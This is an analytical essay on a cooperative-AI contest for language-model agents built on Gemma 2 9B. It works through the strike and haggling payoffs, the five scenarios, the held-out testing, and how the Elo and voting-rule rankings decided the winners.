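Striking is clearly the cooperative strategy, but whether it benefits a worker depends on what the others do. If three of the other four workers strike, the fifth decides the result and gains 4 by joining them. If all four others strike, a worker who stays on the job collects the higher wage without giving up a day's pay, which contradicts the claim that only cooperative agents do well.

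### The strike in both modes

In the resident cases below, four copies of the focal agent play alongside one background worker, while in the visitor cases one focal agent plays alongside four background workers.

| Mode | Background workers | Focal agents' choice | Share of all workers on strike | Pay of each focal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | One who never strikes | Strike | 80% | 12 |
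| Resident | One who never strikes | Work | 0% | 8 |
| Resident | One who always strikes | Strike | 100% | 12 |
| Resident | One who always strikes | Work | 20% | 8 |
| Visitor | Four who always strike | Strike | 100% | 12 |
| Visitor | Four who always strike | Work | 80% | 14 |
| Visitor | Four who never strike | Strike | 20% | 6 |
| Visitor | Four who never strike | Work | 0% | 8 |

In resident mode, striking raises both the focal agents' pay and the share of workers on strike. If an agent tries to leave the striking to others, its copies do the same and the strike fails. In the scenario with one worker who never strikes, the four copies win the strike and earn 12 each, but that worker earns 14, which shows the limits of the evolutionary analogy.

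The two measures conflict in both visitor-mode cases. If the focal agent joins four committed strikers, it earns more by working, but doing so lowers the share of strikers. If it joins four workers who will never strike, it can raise that share only by striking itself, which loses it a day's pay and gains it nothing.

Smith and colleagues propose scoring a focal agent by the proportion of the population playing "jointly-cooperative" strategies. If "jointly" means that the strategies must succeed together, a lone striker might not count, in which case striking and working would both score zero. Even then, an agent would get no credit for recognising that the strike was hopeless. But the organisers wanted agents to recognise such situations, and included some uncooperative populations in the final evaluation for that purpose. They also told entrants to build agents that cooperate while avoiding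 irrational losses.

Averaging the four cases shows how much the choice of measure matters. The last strategy in this table assumes the agent can tell whether it is among copies of itself.

| Focal agent's strategy | Average pay | Average share on strike |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 9.5 | 25% |
| Always strikes | 10.5 | 75% |
| Strikes unless the others never will | 11 | 70% |
| Strikes only among its own copies | 11.5 | 65% |

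The agent that always works comes last on both measures, but the measures rank the other three in opposite orders. The agent with the highest pay cooperates with copies of itself and takes advantage of strangers, which is nearly the opposite of what the contest was meant to find.

A fifth scenario can change this. Suppose the focal agent is a visitor among three workers who strike and one who refuses, so its choice decides the result. The agent that strikes only among its own copies earns 8, and its average falls to 10.8. The agent that strikes except when the others never will earns 12 and moves ahead with an average of 11.2. Whether a strike is cooperation-eliciting depends on who else is there, which is the dependence on co-players that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo described.

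### Making cooperation pay

In the example, the focal agent knows that the committed strikers will strike. Uncertainty about this would make striking more attractive. Suppose that at most one of the four others will give up and work, and that this happens with probability *q*. The focal agent earns 12 if it strikes, whether or not this happens. If it works, it expects 14 × (1 − *q*) + 8 × *q* = 14 − 6*q*. Striking is therefore better when *q* is more than one third.

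If the focal agent strikes, the five workers' total expected pay is 60 + 2*q*. If it works, the total is 62 − 28*q*, because a single dropout ruins the strike. Striking is therefore better for the group when *q* is more than one fifteenth. When *q* is between one fifteenth and one third, the agent's own goals conflict with the group's welfare, because working raises its own expected pay but lowers the workers' total.

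Repetition can also bring the agent's interests into line with the group's. If a second dispute follows on the same terms, and the others refuse to strike again beside anyone who worked through the first, an agent that strikes both times earns 12 + 12 = 24, while one that works both times earns 14 + 8 = 22. This works only if the others notice who stayed on the job and are willing to give up a pay rise in response. A designer who wants a cooperation-eliciting scenario has to build these reactions into the background players.

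If the designers succeed in every scenario, the choice between counting cooperators and counting the agent's earnings matters little, because cooperative agents come out ahead on both. The contest report's formal protocol scores the share of cooperators, but its appendix describes scores based on individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation had likewise told entrants that it would rank agents by average returns. In the appendix, Smith and colleagues also weaken the claim that connects the two measures, writing only that defecting "typically" lowered social welfare and the defector's own results. In a scenario like the visitor case with four committed strikers, a ranking by returns rewards the agent that lets the others strike.

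### Avoiding comparisons of welfare

Smith and colleagues argue that scoring behaviour already known to be cooperative avoids the philosophical problem of comparing welfare between persons. Judging whether an action increased total welfare requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and there is no agreed unit for doing so.

The strike has this problem once the employer is included. If everyone works on all four days, the employer pays 40 in wages. If all five strike on day one, the employer pays 60 and also loses a day's work. The workers' gain of 20 comes entirely from the employer. It might still increase total welfare if the money matters more to the workers than to the employer, but philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. A designer who simply classes striking as cooperative can count the strikers without settling that dispute.

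This is a sensible choice for a competition that needs a clear score, but it still depends on a judgement about what counts as cooperative. Classing the strike as cooperative treats the workers as the group that matters. The employer might reasonably say that turning up for work is the cooperative choice. Agents that write in plain English can also propose actions the designer didn't classify, such as a petition or a go-slow, and someone then has to decide whether these are cooperative.

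Counting cooperators can favour an outcome that is worse for some workers and better for none. If all five workers strike, each earns 12. If only four strike and the strike succeeds, those four still earn 12 each and the fifth earns 14, but the share of cooperators falls from 100 to 80 per cent. A fifth striker protects the strike if one of the others drops out. If the other four are certain to strike, however, the fifth raises the score by giving up 2 without helping any other worker.

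A designer could avoid comparing welfare between parties without relying on such a classification. An outcome is a mutual gain if each party ends up better off than it would have been otherwise, and the designer can check this for each party separately. Each of the five strikers is better off, with 12 instead of 8, but the employer isn't. This check shows who lost from the strike, but it can't determine whether the strike was worth it overall.

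## The contest's scenarios, rules and held-out test

The invented strike among five workers lasted one day, but in the contest's version workers decide every day whether to strike and can argue about it between decisions. This is one of five substrates the organisers wrote. Smith and colleagues describe all five as similar in structure to social dilemmas, in which each player has a reason to act selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do.

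### Five situations

In the strike substrate, *Labor Collective Action*, the characters are workers, a labour organiser and a boss. If enough workers strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but anyone who goes to work earns that day's pay. Wage cuts give the workers more reason to strike. The workers face this choice on several days, so a worker who breaks the strike gets a reputation for it, and the others have time to change that worker's mind.

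The main characters in *State Formation* are the elders of two villages threatened by raiders. They must negotiate an alliance and decide what each village will contribute. They must also win over influential villagers at home and then keep to the agreement. Defence protects people whether or not they contribute to it, so each village would prefer the other to provide it. In one transcript from the contest, a character called Ella asks Victoria to back an alliance with Logan, and steers the conversation back to joint patrols when cultural exchange comes up.

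*Haggling* is set in a town called Fruitville, where two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit for several rounds. A merchant who asks too much may lose the sale, but giving way too easily reduces profit. In one transcript, Maeve Parsnipvale is selling bruised apples. She says she paid two coins for each, offers them at one and a half, and later comes down to one and a quarter. If she is telling the truth, she would lose three quarters of a coin on each apple at that price. The sale could still make sense if nobody else will buy bruised apples, but the agent has to work that out before it agrees.

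In *Pub Coordination*, the players are friends choosing where to spend the evening. They want to be together, but they have different favourite pubs. Suppose, for illustration, that being with a friend is worth 2 and being in one's favourite pub is worth 1. If Ana and Ben meet at Ana's favourite, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 1 each.

Pubs can also close unexpectedly, and the friends can share news and try to persuade one another before they choose. If Ana's favourite pub has closed and Ben tells her, she should go with him to his favourite. But Ben would also gain from telling her this if it were false, so Ana has to decide whether to believe him. Trust can therefore matter even in a substrate that Smith and colleagues describe as having "no explicit conflict".

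*Reality Show* is the most abstract of the five. Contestants play a series of small games, and before each one they can discuss what to do. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, all classics of game theory. The table below shows how they differ, using illustrative payoffs for two players rather than the contest's own.

| A player's payoff | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
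|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by doing whatever the other does.

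Talking beforehand helps more in some of these games than in others. In the Stag Hunt, a player who believes a partner's promise to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes that promise can expect to get 5 by defecting, so a promise is reliable only if breaking it hurts the player later.

Playing a series of games can discourage defection, as a second dispute did in the strike example, because an agent that defects may lose its partner's future cooperation. This threat doesn't work in the last game if the players know it is the last. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects from then on. Over four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 4 × 3 = 12, while one that always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. An agent that defects only in the last round earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14.

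### The eight tags

The organisers tagged the substrates with the abilities they thought an agent would need. They did this before the contest began, so they couldn't choose tags to fit the results.

| Tag | What it requires of an agent | Substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Get the best possible outcome for itself by communicating with others | Haggling, State Formation |
| Persuasion | Convince others with reasoned arguments while remaining cooperative | Reality Show, Pub Coordination, Labor Collective Action, State Formation |
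| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Recognise uncooperative actions and penalise them appropriately, so that cooperation lasts | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action |
| Calculation | Reason with numbers about payoffs and strategies | Reality Show, Haggling, Labor Collective Action |
| Coordination | Match its choices to other players' for mutual benefit | Pub Coordination |
| Hidden information | Act under uncertainty, or infer missing facts, when some players know things that others don't | Pub Coordination |
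| Social networks | Deal with relationships that affect how players influence one another | Pub Coordination |
| Convention following | Adopt and keep to norms that emerge as the players interact | Reality Show |

The tags are the organisers' guesses about what makes a situation hard, and some are debatable. Only *Pub Coordination* has the hidden-information tag, though a merchant in *Haggling* may not know the lowest price another merchant would accept. No tag covers keeping promises, even though *State Formation* tests whether agents follow through on agreements and the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed promise-keeping first among the skills the contest would test.

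The tags also overlap with the substrates, which makes results harder to interpret. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to *Pub Coordination*, so a low score there isn't enough to tell which of them caused it. Persuasion applies to every substrate except *Haggling*, so comparing substrates with and without persuasion just compares *Haggling* with all the others.

### What entrants submitted

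Entrants submitted only a scaffold. The organisers connected every scaffold to the same language model, the version of Gemma 2 9B that Google had trained to follow instructions. The "9B" refers to its nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Teams could design and train their agents however they liked, but during the evaluation each agent had to run without plug-ins, outside databases or any service the organisers hadn't provided. The organisers also limited how many times an agent could call the model on each step and how long its prompts and replies could be, which they compared to a weight category in sport. Without such limits, an agent could use the model to generate a hundred possible actions, critique each one and pick the best.

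The limit on model calls per step also kept the amount of computation in the evaluation predictable. In a hypothetical run with five agents taking 20 steps each, a limit of 5 calls per step would allow the agents at most 500 calls, while a limit of 50 would allow 5,000. The game master's calls would be additional.

Every final team had to show its source code to the organisers privately, and the organisers could withhold prizes from teams that didn't release it publicly. Nobody could join more than one team. The organisers also provided an online notebook in which people with little programming experience could build an agent with little or no code.

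### Why everyone used Gemma 2 9B

The organisers compared Gemma 2 with other models, including Llama and Mistral, and judged that it gave the best performance for its cost. They also had every team use the same model so that none could win by paying for a more powerful one, and so that differences between models couldn't explain why one team's scaffold beat another's.

This choice limits the contest's ranking of scaffolds to the model used. Suppose one scaffold does arithmetic in code and another helps the agent guess what its partner wants. On a small model that is bad at arithmetic, the first might score 0.5 and the second 0.4. On a larger model that can do the arithmetic without help, the first might score 0.6 and the second 0.7. A contest run only on the small model would correctly rank the first scaffold higher for that model, but the order would be reversed on the larger one.

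A weak model also makes failures hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce relevant output, and they acknowledge that this limits what we can learn about cooperation from the contest. In a survey after the contest, entrants named the model's behaviour and reasoning as their hardest problem. They often found that an agent's actions didn't match what it had said. If an agent promises to strike and then goes to work, it may be following a deceptive strategy, or the model may have lost track of the promise.

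The same weakness probably affected the simulated world. According to Smith and colleagues, repeating the experiments requires no computing resources beyond access to Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that the game master and the background players ran on it too. Every entrant faced the same unreliable game master, which is fair between teams on average, but an agent could still lose points because the game master misinterpreted a good offer.

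Teams with more money still had an advantage even though they all used the same model, because they could pay for more computing power and run more tests before submitting. Of the 20 final teams that answered the survey, 14 felt held back by limited computing resources and 6 said they had enough. Some had trouble reproducing the official evaluation on their own machines. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that contestants received $33,000 in computing support, less than the $50,000 in credits it had advertised.

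Entrants also complained that the evaluation model had changed partway through the contest, so they could not easily compare new scores with earlier ones. That would have made it harder to tell whether a revised agent had improved. The published results, however, all come from a single model.

### The development phase

Smith and colleagues report that the development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024 and that final submissions were due on 19 November. Announcements made before the contest gave 31 October as the end of the development phase, with a start date of 18 September in the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries and 10 September in MIT CBMM's announcement. The organisers may have extended the deadline, since Smith and colleagues' report was written last, but none of these sources explains the difference.

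During this phase, teams tested their agents on public scenarios through Codabench, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each team could submit once every 24 hours and received an automatic score. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard but didn't count towards the final ranking.

Designers can learn something about the test from scores alone. If a change raises an agent's score, its designer will keep it, whether it has improved the agent's judgement or merely suits those particular scenarios. After enough attempts, an agent can adapt well to the public scenarios without getting any better at cooperating elsewhere. A limit of one submission a day slows this down, but on the dates in the contest report, a team could still make about 60 attempts.

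Teams also learned from one another through the leaderboard, by watching which agents were doing well and trying to guess from their names how they worked. A few teams therefore chose names that didn't reveal their approach. Positions changed so often that several teams aimed for steady results instead of an occasional high score.

The contest attracted 197 people, about a third as many as the previous year's Melting Pot competition. They made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered an agent in the final evaluation. The earlier hackathon had its own $2,000 prize pool. Besides the prize money, top performers in the contest could help write its report, and nearly 70 entrants are listed as co-authors on the version Smith and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025.

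### The held-out scenarios

The organisers evaluated the submitted agents on 14 held-out scenarios. These used the same five substrates, but with a different time and place and a different number of players. The 2023 competition had changed only the players, not the description of the world. It is debatable how new a situation becomes when its setting changes.

A strategy that worked in earlier scenarios can fail when the number of players changes. If an agent has learned to strike whenever three other workers do, it will strike too early in a factory where a strike needs seven workers to succeed. To do well in both factories, it has to find out how many strikers are needed and estimate how many there will be. A new setting tests whether the agent recognises a familiar choice in an unfamiliar story.

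Fourteen scenarios can't be split equally among five substrates, so if every scenario carried the same weight, some kinds of situation affected the result more than others. That might have helped or hurt an agent that was good at haggling, for example.

The final evaluation also used new background players, in both resident and visitor mode. The larger change was that some background populations offered no opportunity to cooperate, whereas all those in the development phase would cooperate under the right conditions.

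Entrants got little help in preparing for uncooperative partners. Smith and colleagues write that they guaranteed cooperative populations in both phases, but later write that some of the evaluation populations were uncooperative. Designers could not have learned from the public scores that an agent was too trusting, which was the weakness of Melting Pot's prosocial agents. Only the instruction to avoid irrational losses gave careful designers some reason to plan for bad partners.

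The best agents then advanced to a final round of cross-play, in which they interacted with one another. Smith and colleagues refer to both a top five and a top six. The six agents in their final tables are five submissions and the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent.

Cross-play removes some of the organisers' control over the test, because they can design a background player so that agents benefit from cooperating with it, but they can't do this for an agent that another team wrote. An agent that had done well by exploiting generous background players might meet others that did the same. Cross-play makes the final a more realistic test of dealing with strangers but a less repeatable one, because a different set of finalists could have produced a different winner.

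### The veil of ignorance

The organisers called the entrants' lack of information a "veil of ignorance", a phrase they took from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thought this ignorance made the choice fair, because people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor, or what talents they will have, can't design the rules to suit themselves.

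The contest kept designers ignorant to make them build agents that could cope with new cases, not to ensure fairness between the characters. The people in Rawls's thought experiment choose principles that everyone will live under, whereas an entrant chose how one agent would behave and was free to care only about its score.

The contest's agents can also learn about their circumstances during play, whereas the people in Rawls's thought experiment must settle on their principles before they learn anything about themselves. A worker can ask the others whether they intend to strike, and a merchant can learn from a refusal that the price was too high. Smith and colleagues expected a good agent to use such information to work out what counts as cooperation in its situation.

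In both cases, the ignorance is only partial. Rawls lets the people behind his veil know general facts about economics and human psychology. The contest's entrants knew how the organisers intended to measure cooperation, and they had practised on the same five substrates.

Smith and colleagues also use the phrase in a second sense, closer to Rawls's. Each agent in a simulation plays a character with its own memories, personality and social position, and the entrant doesn't know beforehand who that character will be. Smith and colleagues write that this life history stays hidden from the "decision process". But they also explain that agents act on their personal history, so they probably mean that it is hidden from the designer, not from the agent.

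When copies of one agent play most of the characters, this second kind of ignorance can make a selfish designer care about both sides of a deal. Suppose a crate of fruit is worth 8 coins to the buyer and 5 to the seller, copies of the same agent play both merchants, and the score is the average of their gains. At a price of 6, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 1. At a price of 7, the buyer gains 1 and the seller gains 2. The average is 1.5 either way, but zero if the copies bargain so hard that they never agree.

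The designer therefore gains nothing by favouring buyers over sellers, but has a strong reason to make sure they reach a deal. The price does matter when the agent bargains with a stranger, because the stranger's gain doesn't count towards the agent's score.

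## Scores, rankings and who won

The contest needed comparable scores for strikes, alliances and evenings at the pub, as well as for fruit sales, where each merchant's gain is easy to calculate. It also needed a way to turn those scores into a ranking of 26 agents. The organisers' choices at each step affected who reached the final. The agent that led before the final came fourth or last in it, depending on the method.

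As the strike example showed, it matters whether an agent's score is the share of players who cooperate or the agent's own return, the total reward it collects. Smith and colleagues describe both. Their appendix says that each environment had a reward model, a language model that gave each agent a number based on the outcome the game master had produced. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, said the ranking would be based on average returns, which such a model could supply.

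Smith and colleagues seem to have used returns, not shares of players, as the scores. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and replaced any score of minus infinity. Shares of players would have needed neither step, because they already lie between 0 and 1.

The contest paper doesn't give the scoring formula for any of the five substrates, saying only that scoring depended heavily on the environment. The code was released as version 1.8.9 of the Concordia library, so anyone can check how each scenario turned outcomes into numbers and how much the language model had to judge. Code can read an agreed price exactly, but a model that has to decide from a long transcript whether a village kept its word may get it wrong, as the judge in Hsu and Lu's experiment sometimes did. Such mistakes would mostly add noise to the contest's ranking, unless the model had a consistent bias, such as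 giving higher scores to polite agents.

### Rescaling

Each scenario had a theoretical minimum and maximum score. Smith and colleagues used these limits to rescale an agent's raw score:

rescaled score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a crate of fruit is worth 8 coins to a buyer, the seller won't accept less than 5, and the highest possible price is 10.

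| Outcome for the buyer | Gain in coins | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at 5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Buys at 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Buys nothing | 0 | 0.4 |
| Buys at 10 | −2 | 0.0 |

An agent that refused every offer would still score 0.4 here, so a rescaled score isn't the percentage of the available gains that an agent got.

The formula can't handle a score of minus infinity, and a single one would make any average that included it minus infinity too. Smith and colleagues replaced such scores with the theoretical minimum but don't explain how they arose.

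The result also depends on whether the limits take the other players into account. In the invented strike, a worker's pay could be anything from 6 to 14, but a visitor among four workers who never strike can earn only 6 or 8. The visitor's best choice, which earns 8, scores 0.25 if the limits are 6 and 14 and 1 if they are 6 and 8. Smith and colleagues say they defined limits for each scenario, and a scenario includes its background players, but they don't say how they calculated the limits.

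The paper seems inconsistent about how much rescaling achieves. Its main text justifies using Elo ratings on the grounds that random settings make raw scores impossible to compare between agents or scenarios, while its appendix says that rescaling makes the scores directly comparable. Rescaling puts every scenario on the same range but doesn't make them equally difficult. A score of 0.5 against a stubborn merchant may take more skill than 0.8 against a generous one.

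### The average score

The average agent scored 0.426 across all scenarios, with a standard error of 0.005. Agents did fairly badly in most scenarios, but they averaged more than half of the theoretical maximum in several and close to 90 per cent of it in one. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for improvement. That is probably right, but if some of the maximums can't be reached with the partners provided, the room for improvement is smaller than the gap between 0.426 and 1.

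The contest measured cooperation less precisely than the small standard error may suggest. That error implies a range of about 0.416 to 0.436, but it doesn't account for the organisers' choice of scenarios. If, for example, the averages for the 14 scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error from the choice of scenarios alone would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.05, which is ten times as large. Another 14 scenarios of the same kind could then easily have produced an average of 0.35 or 0.5.

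### Comparison with the rational agent

A baseline helps in interpreting the submissions' scores because it faces the same scenarios. By Elo rating, the organisers' rational agent came 16th out of 26, below 15 of the 25 submissions. The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports that 15 submissions did better than its highest baseline. But the submission just above the rational agent was only three points ahead of it, and the two just below were only one point behind.

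Smith and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression to the scores to find out which differences were large enough to take seriously. They used a beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1. They estimated the difficulty of each scenario and how much better or worse each submission did than the rational agent. Each estimated difference came with a range that, under the model, had a 95 per cent chance of containing the true difference.

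Only five submissions did significantly better than the rational agent baseline. Most did about as well or significantly worse. So at least ten of the 15 submissions that ranked above the baseline did not clearly beat it.

The regression expresses differences in log-odds, where the log-odds of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A score of 0.426 has log-odds of about −0.3. An agent 0.2 better on this scale would have log-odds of about −0.1, which is a score of 0.48.

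Five is more than luck would normally produce. If all 25 submissions were exactly as good as the baseline, a conventional test at this level would, on average, wrongly identify fewer than one of them as better. But these comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the rational agent as the baseline. If that agent had a few unlucky runs, several submissions would look better at once.

### Elo ratings

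The organisers' main ranking used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A lesson from Carnegie Mellon University that applies it to American football gives the usual formula for the score that player A can expect against player B:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Before the final, the top-rated agent, in2ai_megamind, had a rating of 1588, and the rational agent had 1477. With a lead of 111 points, the top agent's expected score against the rational agent is 1/(1 + 10^(−111/400)), or about 65 per cent, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. The same formula gives it 73 per cent against the bottom agent, rated 1412, and 54 per cent against the fifth, rated 1562.

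After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the adjustment. The Carnegie Mellon lesson uses a K of 20. With that value, in2ai_megamind would gain about 7 points for beating the rational agent and lose about 13 for losing to it. Smith and colleagues don't give their value of K or confirm that they used the usual 400-point scale, which these percentages assume.

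The submissions did not play one another at this stage, so a "win" presumably meant getting a higher score than another agent in the same scenario. An agent that beats a rival by 0.01 in nine scenarios and loses by 0.5 in the tenth then wins nine games out of ten, even though its average score is lower. This doesn't seem to have made much difference in the contest, since Smith and colleagues found that the Elo ratings closely matched the ranking by average score.

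Elo also assumes that advantages add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should score 64 per cent against B and 76 per cent against C. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no set of ratings can give the right predictions. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when advantages don't add up as Elo assumes, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

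A player's score can also change when similar competitors join. Suppose three players face each other, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each scores 50 per cent. If two more rock players join, paper's score rises to 75 per cent and scissors' falls to 25, although neither has changed its strategy. Several of the contest's entrants had similar ideas, and two of the 25 submissions, for example, had "loss aversion" in their names. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to solve this problem with a method that gives the same ratings when copies of a strategy are added.

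### Voting rules

Because of Elo's weaknesses, Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with rules designed for elections. Each scenario counts as a voter, and its ballot lists the agents in order of their scores in that scenario. Different rules can produce different rankings from the same ballots. Suppose three agents face nine scenarios. A outscores B in seven, B outscores C in six, and C outscores A in five.

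| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland's method | An agent gets one point for each rival it beats on most ballots, and half a point for a tie | A, B and C tie with one point each |
| Ranked Pairs | Accept the victories in order of size, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted | A, then B, then C |
| Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Find a lottery over the agents whose random pick no rival would beat on balance; rank the agents by their chances in it, remove them and repeat | C (5/9), then A (3/9), then B (1/9) |
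| Total wins, which decide the order in Elo when every pair meets equally often | Add up each agent's wins | A (11), then B and C (8 each) |

Each of these results is correct under its own method. Copeland's method counts wins regardless of their size. Ranked Pairs discards C's win over A because it is the narrowest of the three. The lottery gives C the best chance because C is the only agent that beats A, which wins most often overall.

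The contest itself probably had a cycle like this. In the Maximal Lotteries table, three agents share the group below the leader, with scores of 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. The decimals seem to be each agent's chance in the lottery, because they add up to 1 in every shared group, apart from rounding. The rule typically produces a group of three when each agent beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

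Smith and colleagues also tried an experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation, which treats each of an agent's several runs of a scenario as a separate election instead of combining the runs first. An agent that scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in three runs would have a higher average than one that scored 0.4 each time, but would lose to it in two of the three runs.

How to pick the best of several general-purpose agents is an open research question. Manfred Diaz, who co-wrote the contest report, also worked on *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). It won the best-paper award at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2025 best paper, best demo, and distinguished dissertation award* (2025).

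### The held-out ranking

The table below shows how some of the leading agents and the rational agent ranked in the held-out stage, before the final. An equals sign marks a tie. The loss-aversion agent's full name is hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
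| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

Only in2ai_megamind was in the top three by every ranking method at this stage. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, placed anywhere from joint second to 13th, depending on the method. Smith and colleagues write that the top three agents "consistently emerged as the strongest performers" across all the methods, which is true of the final but not of this stage.

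Its worst position was under Evaluation without Aggregation, possibly because it did very well in a few runs and less well in the rest, which would help its average but not its run-by-run record. fluffyagent_v16 had the highest score by this method, and Smith and colleagues call it the "sole winner", but it apparently shared the top group with four other agents and had only a one-in-three chance in their lottery.

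The Ranked Pairs table may show Copeland points, calculated from ballots prepared differently from those behind the Copeland table. The agent in2ai_megamind scored all 25 possible Copeland points, so it must have beaten every other agent on most ballots. Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but the published table has it tied with super_agent, so the two tables can't both be correct for the same ballots. The scores in the Ranked Pairs table also add up to 325, exactly the total that Copeland's method gives for 26 agents. If the table does show Copeland points, some of the changes in position come from how the data was prepared and not from the voting rule.

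The five best submissions by Elo went through to the final, where the rational agent joined them as the sixth player. The agent that had come sixth, larg_best_option_agent, didn't take part. It was four Elo points behind the loss-aversion agent, so the loss-aversion agent would be expected to outscore it in less than 51 per cent of comparisons.

The finalists would have been different under other methods. Agent xaurish_v2v_agent would have replaced super_agent under Copeland's method. Under Maximal Lotteries, xaurish_v2v_agent would have replaced the loss-aversion agent, which finished third. The published Ranked Pairs ranking and Evaluation without Aggregation would have left out taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner.

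Smith and colleagues also write that taehun_cgcal was never among the top five submissions during evaluation, but in the same sentence they rank it fourth by Elo, which matches their table. It was also in the top five under two of the voting rules. They label the Elo table a reproduction of the evaluation phase, so the original ratings may have differed slightly, but an agent outside the top five should not have reached the final.

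### The final

In the final, the agents played with one another. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with taehun_cgcal, which looked for common ground with other agents while considering its own expected profit. Avinaash Anand K came second with fluffyagent_v16, and Hyeonggeun Yun came third with the loss-aversion agent. All three had entered alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave honourable mentions to the two larger teams in the final: Sneheel Sarangi and Chetan Talele for super_agent, and Aleksey Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev and Ilya Makarov for in2ai_megamind.

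| Agent | Elo, held-out stage | Elo, final | Lead over rational agent, held-out stage | Lead over rational agent, final | Place in final by all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 87 | 102 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 | 100 | 79 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 | 85 | 74 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 89 | 17 | 5 |
| rational_agent | 1477 | 1459 | – | – | 6 |
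| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 111 | −26 | 4 |

Ratings from the two stages aren't directly comparable, because each set averages 1500 and the final had a stronger field. For instance, the winner's rating fell by three points, but its lead over the rational agent grew. In the earlier stage, in2ai_megamind had the largest lead of the five over the rational agent, but it fell behind that agent in the final and finished last by Elo.

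The voting rules put in2ai_megamind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. An agent can beat a rival on most ballots and still have a lower Elo rating if it loses heavily to others. If in2ai_megamind won 55 per cent of its comparisons with super_agent and with the rational agent, but only 20 per cent against each of the top three, it would win 34 per cent overall. If the rational agent won 45 per cent against everyone, it would lose to every rival but have a better overall record than in2ai_megamind. Smith and colleagues don't publish the results for each pair, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

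They also calculated Elo ratings for the two stages combined. The top three are in the same order as in the final, with ratings of 1546, 1526 and 1524, but the rational agent drops to last place with 1443, behind in2ai_megamind with 1475. According to the text of their report, this calculation included the development phase, but the table's heading refers to the evaluation phase, which is more likely to be correct.

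### What a final among six can establish

Smith and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the organisers made or give margins of error for the Elo ratings, so it is hard to tell whether the winner was better than the agent in second place. Their ratings of 1561 and 1538 imply an expected score of 53.3 per cent for the winner, and it would take nearly 900 independent comparisons to bring the margin of error down to the size of that small advantage. Second and third place were five points apart, and separating them would take more than 18,000 comparisons. About 50 would be enough for the winner's 102-point lead over the rational agent, the baseline. It is therefore plausible that the winner, taehun_cgcal, was better than the baseline against these opponents, but the order of the top three could be due to luck.

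All the methods produced the same top three, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the result is robust. The agreement shows that the choice of voting rule didn't decide who won the final. But every method used the same games, so any luck in those games affected all the rankings. If the organisers had run the final again, the result might have been different under any of the rules.

Luck probably also explains part of the drop for in2ai_megamind. An agent that comes top of a field of 26 has usually been lucky as well as good, and tends to do less well the next time. Four of the five submissions in the final had a smaller lead over the rational agent than before. Another likely cause is the change of partners, from the organisers' background players to agents built by other entrants. The organisers could have separated these explanations by retesting the finalists with the original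 background players. A similar drop there would suggest luck, while a return to the earlier order would suggest that the change of partners was the cause.

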